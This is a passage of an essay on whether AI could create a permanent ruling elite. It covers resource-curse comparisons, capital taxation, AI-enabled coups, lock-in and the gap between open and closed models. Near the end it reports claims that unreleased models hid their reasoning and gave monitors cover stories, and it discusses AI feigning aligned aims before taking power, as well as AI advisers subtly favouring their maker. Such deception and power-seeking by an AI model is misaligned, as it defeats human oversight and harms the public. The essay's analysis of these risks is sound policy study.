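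This could replace many of today's rich without helping the poor. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making computers or robots. The new scarce assets may also belong to very few people. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, compared its layers on a single index and found that ownership becomes more concentrated upstream, from the models towards the inputs they depend on.

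Owners might also lose their customers. In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) modelled how AI could hurt the owners of capital as well as workers by shrinking the middle class on which mass consumption depends. Drago and Laine reply that companies could sell to one another and to the very rich, producing energy, robots or rockets instead of consumer goods. This is plausible for a firm that sells electricity, but a supermarket chain would still want customers with money.

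All these calculations assume that property rights survive. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that expecting AI shares to remain valid claims after so great a change shows a lack of imagination, and *Against the Permanent Underclass* similarly argues that wealth has protected its owners poorly in times of transition. If they are right, today's owners might not stay on top, but the people who replaced them could be just as hard to remove.

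In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander called rule by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between two much more likely outcomes, human extinction and plenty for everyone. Even under oligarchs, he thought, philanthropy would make ordinary people rich, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth. This answers a worry about poverty better than one about power, because people made rich by gifts may still have no say in who rules.

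### Why states might stop investing in people

Drago and Laine's fourth premise, which they call the intelligence curse, is that powerful institutions that earn from AI instead of people lose their reason to invest in people. A government that builds schools now gets some of the money back because educated workers pay more tax, and companies offer good pay and perks because they need skilled staff. If AI companies paid most of the tax and machines did the work, neither reason would remain. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would gain nothing by paying them. Losing schools would matter a good deal for the circulation of elites, because schools are one of the main ways able children from poor families become known to anyone with power.

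The argument rests on a comparison with states that depend on oil revenue. Ross, in *Politics of the resource curse*, found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, though this effect seems to have emerged only after the 1970s. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that the political damage may occur only at certain times or in certain places. They point out that the United States and Canada industrialised with the help of resource revenues and remained democratic.

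Similar revenues can also lead to very different results. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, down from 263. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in such states to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken that fear.

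Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per citizen, and the country had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can overcome the resource curse, but they expect AI to create a stronger one, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need people to run them. The comparison with oil states therefore better supports a warning about incentives than a prediction that every state will follow those incentives. Countries that are already democratic when labour-replacing AI arrives would have a much better chance of avoiding the curse.

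### Redistribution by vote

Laine's claim that capital will stay with its current owners relies on *The Great Leveler* (2017), in which the historian Walter Scheidel argued that large reductions in inequality have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or pandemics. Laine infers that voters are unlikely to bring about such reductions by choice. He adds that countries racing to use AI would compete to please investors.

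Scheidel's evidence comes from economies that needed human work, and it is unclear whether redistribution would be easier or harder in one that didn't. Workers would lose the power to strike. But a common argument for low taxes would no longer apply, because high taxes couldn't discourage people from working hard or starting companies. Alexander thought it "pretty likely" that voters would tax the rich more heavily once the rich had become immortal, unemployed and unnecessary to growth. Trammell and Patel agree that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts.

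They propose a high and progressive tax on capital, with heavier taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. In the earlier example, where A earns 10 per cent and B earns 8, an annual tax of 2 per cent on A's wealth would stop the gap from growing. A tax of 5 per cent would halve it about every 25 years. These taxes would slow growth, because under full automation growth depends on how much people save. Inheritance taxes should do less harm, since people tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own, and about half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to spend.

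The greater difficulty is that capital can move. If one country raised its tax, investors could put their new money elsewhere. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade. At 100 per cent, which Trammell and Patel consider as a possibility under automation, it would take a year. They conclude that the tax needs international agreement, and warn that a tax haven could grow too strong for other countries to punish.

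An elite may also use AI to change voters' minds. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval and can pay to shift public opinion. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite divides the public faster. When two elites compete for power, however, each may prefer a more united public, because a divided one is easier for its rival to win over. Elections would then offer some protection, but Laine notes that only about 13 per cent of the world's people live in liberal democracies.

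A vote to tax the owners of AI also has no effect unless the state can enforce the tax. Alexander suggested that the White House ask AI companies to instruct their models to obey the government over the company when the two conflict. That would strengthen elected governments against the owners, but it would also give whoever held office a workforce that did not depend on voters.

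## Whether a ruling group served by AI could still fall

Pareto expected an elite that excluded able people to fall eventually, because those people could lead a revolt. But he thought a revolt also needs followers from below and rulers who are reluctant to use force. If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, excluding able people might no longer endanger the elite.

### The case that overthrow would stop

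Even a dictator relies on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove this check by letting a leader replace these people with systems loyal to him alone. A very small group could then seize a state, even an established democracy, without persuading anyone to help, and could afterwards replace its own supporters. Mosca's second stratum, whose members have often chosen the next ruler, would no longer exist.

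Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect strong pressure to make military and government AI follow the law rather than obey leaders by default. But heads of state would push for AI that obeys them personally, and an army that feared a foreign rival could rush to use AI before anyone had settled whose orders took priority. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

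In *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, the blogger Fernando Borretti argues that a group has political power if it can use force or withhold vital work, and if its members can coordinate. AI could take away all of these, because drones would outfight people with rifles, machines would do the vital work, and surveillance would break up any plot. Full employment wouldn't help if the remaining jobs were in podcasting and fitness instruction, because a strike in those jobs couldn't bring down a government. Borretti admits that the rule is hard to test, because a democracy might look healthy until machines took the last vital jobs. In France, for example, services make up about 80 per cent of the economy, but strikes in the rest can still paralyse the country.

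Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers how AI could reduce rulers' need for other people. European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. A family that owned enough robots could make its own food, clothes and buildings in what Carvalho calls a palace household, and would have little reason to care what happened outside. He presents this as an unlikely catastrophe, but supports one part of it with a finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition AI, which helps to suppress it. So far, such systems assist human police, who could still refuse an order.

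Hadshar thinks power could become just as concentrated without a coup. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she imagined a United States that still held elections. Parties would choose candidates using biased AI from large technology companies. Voters without jobs would back whoever promised the best handouts, and would be content because they were getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment.

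### How a regime could outlive its founders

Old age would still remove even secure rulers. But *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's values after his death. This would be a form of lock-in, a state of affairs that people can hardly change for a very long time.

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution run by AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions, if nothing stronger opposed it. Human institutions drift, partly because each generation understands its instructions a little differently. Because computers can copy software exactly, an institution run by AGI could store its original aims in many places, compare the copies and correct any that had changed.

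Hadshar told Qureshi that past totalitarian regimes fell partly because they had rivals. Other powers conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with states that were governed differently. A single world power would face no such competition. Several powers might also use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among themselves, though she said it was unclear whether this would be technically possible.

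An AI could preserve a regime's aims without keeping the same people in power. A founder's AI might keep following his wishes even when his grandchildren wanted something else. The grandchildren would then have their privileges but no real share in ruling, so in Pareto's terms the family would have dropped out of the governing elite.

### Rivals inside the elite

In Pareto's theory, discontented members of the elite usually lead revolutions, so a ruling group might fall to its own members even if nobody else had any power. *Circulation of Elites in an Adaptive Network Model* (Jochim and Bornholdt, 2025) simulates a society made up entirely of the upper class, with 10,000 agents in its main example. Each agent holds one political view, and links between agents record who depends on whom.

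The program repeatedly picks an agent at random, and then someone that agent depends on. If the two disagree, the second removes the first and installs a replacement who shares his view. If they agree, the second gains another dependant. Agents also adopt views that nobody has held before, at a rate α. Random links also form, so a minor figure can occasionally bring down a major one, much as damaging information can end a career.

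When α is low, one view dominates until its few best-connected holders are gone and another takes over, which happens at fairly regular intervals. When α is high, no view ever gains a lasting majority. Near the boundary between these two patterns, at about 0.14 in one version of the model, long periods of unity end in sudden collapse, and the disunity that follows can also last a long time. Changes among the ten most powerful agents helped to predict changes in the majority, so Jochim and Bornholdt suggest that the views of a few people at the top could give early warning of a shift.

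If α were zero, a single view would last forever. A ruling group could try to bring this about by replacing officials with AI whose aims never changed and by watching the remaining humans for dissent. It would have to be thorough, because in the model even a small supply of new views eventually unseats the dominant one. How long that would take in a real society is unknown, since the model's time units don't correspond to years and Jochim and Bornholdt did not fit it to historical data. They also left out wealth. But the simulation shows that quarrels among the powerful can produce turnover without any pressure from below.

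Turchin expects trouble from people just outside the top positions. In his theory of elite overproduction, conflict grows when more people aspire to join the elite than there are places for. AI could create this situation quickly by replacing lawyers, programmers and managers, who have education, contacts and high expectations. *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* treats these displaced professionals as a potential counter-elite, meaning able and ambitious people shut out of power who organise against those who hold it.

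Professionals displaced by AI would be most dangerous to a ruling group while the state still had human soldiers and officials whom they could win over. Once machines had replaced those as well, a counter-elite would have leaders but no force, unless it had powerful AI of its own. Forethought acknowledges that building robots that match humans at every task still requires significant technical progress. AI will therefore probably displace many lawyers before it displaces infantry, and a ruling group would have to survive the years in between.

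### Guards who replace their masters

Rome's senatorial class largely succeeded in subduing the people below it and lost power anyway. Large landowners drew smaller ones into debt or bought their land, and imperial law later tied many tenants to the land they farmed. But the senators depended on soldiers they no longer commanded to keep the order that protected their estates. Generals installed and deposed emperors, and in the West power passed to mainly Germanic military leaders. By the eighth century the old senatorial class had lost its dominance in almost every part of the former western empire, although some families survived by adapting to the new courts or entering the church.

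Some critics of the idea of a permanent ruling class expect AI to take power from its owners, as Roman armies took it from the senators. But Roman soldiers had ambitions of their own. An AI without ambitions would have no reason to take over, so its owners would share the senators' fate only if it disobeyed them or someone else gained command of it.

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti says he thinks the state could bring down wealthy owners. He imagines a war in which the state wants factories and planes, and their owners object. The owners have shares but no army, and nobody needs their skills. Governments now have a reason to respect property, because people work less hard if they expect the state to take the proceeds. AI would keep working as before, so the state could expropriate the owners and lose little. This argument is strong for a state at war, but in peacetime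 it depends on Borretti's view that the rich have little political power, which he concedes many readers will reject.

The politicians and generals would then lose power too. People need sleep and think slowly, so a state that let AI make its military decisions would have an advantage over one that waited for human approval. Each side would hand over more decisions, until the humans in charge only picked from options that AI had drawn up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that humans could lose influence over economies and states little by little as AI takes over their roles, without any AI planning a takeover.

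Perfectly obedient AI would not prevent this kind of loss, because the rulers themselves would be handing over the decisions. Competition drives them to do so. A group with no serious rivals could decide slowly and keep the important choices for itself. If it still lost control to AI, Pareto's cycle would not resume, because no other group of people would have risen to take its place.

### Rulers who lose their ability or nerve

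AI might give rulers the combination of intelligence and force that Pareto thought would make their rule permanent. An AI adviser could do the planning, and AI soldiers would not be afraid to fight. A foolish heir would do less damage if he took good advice.

Carvalho gives several reasons why people who rely on AI might become less capable. They may stop bothering to learn. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode system matched the median entrant in coding competitions, and its successor beat 85 per cent of entrants, which gave students less reason to take up coding. AI may also take over the routine early-career work that trains the judgement people need later. And because people learn from parents, teachers and colleagues, a loss of skill can spread. Carvalho was writing about workers, but his argument could also apply to rulers' children, who would have the best AI and perhaps the least need to learn.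 The argument is a conjecture, and he notes that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, medicine and programming.

Rulers who could not judge an AI's advice would depend on whoever had shaped the AI. 80,000 Hours warns that AI systems might subtly favour the companies that built them, even if nobody intended it. In its invented scenario, a council of American officials and executives uses AI from a single company, Apex. The advice tilts each decision towards Apex's interests, and less advanced models cannot detect the bias. Apex's executives end up ruling without a revolt, much as the chief ministers Mosca described took over from idle kings.

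If the advisers were faithful, however, the rulers might decay without losing power. Abler people from below would have little chance against an obedient AI army, and the likely result would be a long period of incompetent government.

### New technology that overturns old holdings

A ruling group whose position rested on one kind of AI could lose it through technological change, as earlier elites did. After Japan's Meiji restoration of 1868, samurai who had trained with the sword all their lives were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles and artillery. Carvalho mentions the samurai as people whose whole position in society was about to disappear. Other technologies have shifted power more slowly. 80,000 Hours notes that printing moved it from the church towards city merchants, and factory machines moved it from landowners to capitalists.

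A group with the best AI would probably make the next important discovery itself, and it could forbid others to look for one. That protection would fail if outsiders learned to build powerful AI cheaply. Carvalho took this possibility more seriously after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the leading American systems with less computing power. If AGI also turned out to be cheap, every country could have its own, and no company could coerce its customers by cutting them off. He still thought this outcome far from certain, because governments might restrict AI on security grounds, and companies that sold AI applications might become dominant instead of those that built the models.

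Cheap AI would give more groups machines to work and fight with, so rivals to the rulers could return. This could happen even though human labour would not become valuable again and rulers would still not need popular consent.

### Who has the best AI, and whether it obeys

The case for a permanent ruling group assumes that AI obeys its owners and that one group has much better AI than anyone else. The table shows where each assumption is needed.

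| Threat to the ruling group | Reply | Must AI obey? | Must access be exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals inside the elite | They cannot win over AI soldiers and officials | Yes | Yes, or rivals could use AI of their own |
| Guards who replace their masters | AI has no ambitions, and rulers without rivals can keep decisions for themselves | Yes | Yes, because competition pushes rulers to hand over decisions |
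| Loss of ability or nerve | AI advisers and soldiers make up for weak rulers | Yes | Only if outsiders could otherwise exploit the weakness |
| New technology | The rulers discover it first or suppress it | Yes | Yes |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of how exclusive access is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag shows little sign of growing. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

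A company that releases its best model therefore keeps only a short lead, though three months could still be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. A downloaded model is of limited use in a conflict without the data centres to run millions of copies. Raschka points out that his comparison covers only public models, so companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

Their private models do seem to be well ahead. More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. People at both companies are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Access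 would then be much more exclusive than it appears from the figures for public models.

The models' obedience looks far less secure. The same sources told Mills that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a cover story. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

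The sources are anonymous, and misbehaviour in a test is far from seizing a state. But if the sources are right, the models that outsiders cannot use are also the ones their owners can rely on least. A small group would have both exclusive access and reliable control only if researchers learned to control such models while access stayed restricted. Until then, anyone planning to rule through the models would have to worry about losing power to them, and 80,000 Hours thinks this fear might deter some people from trying. According to Forethought, those who went ahead with an AI that only pretended to share their aims might well succeed until the AI took power for itself.
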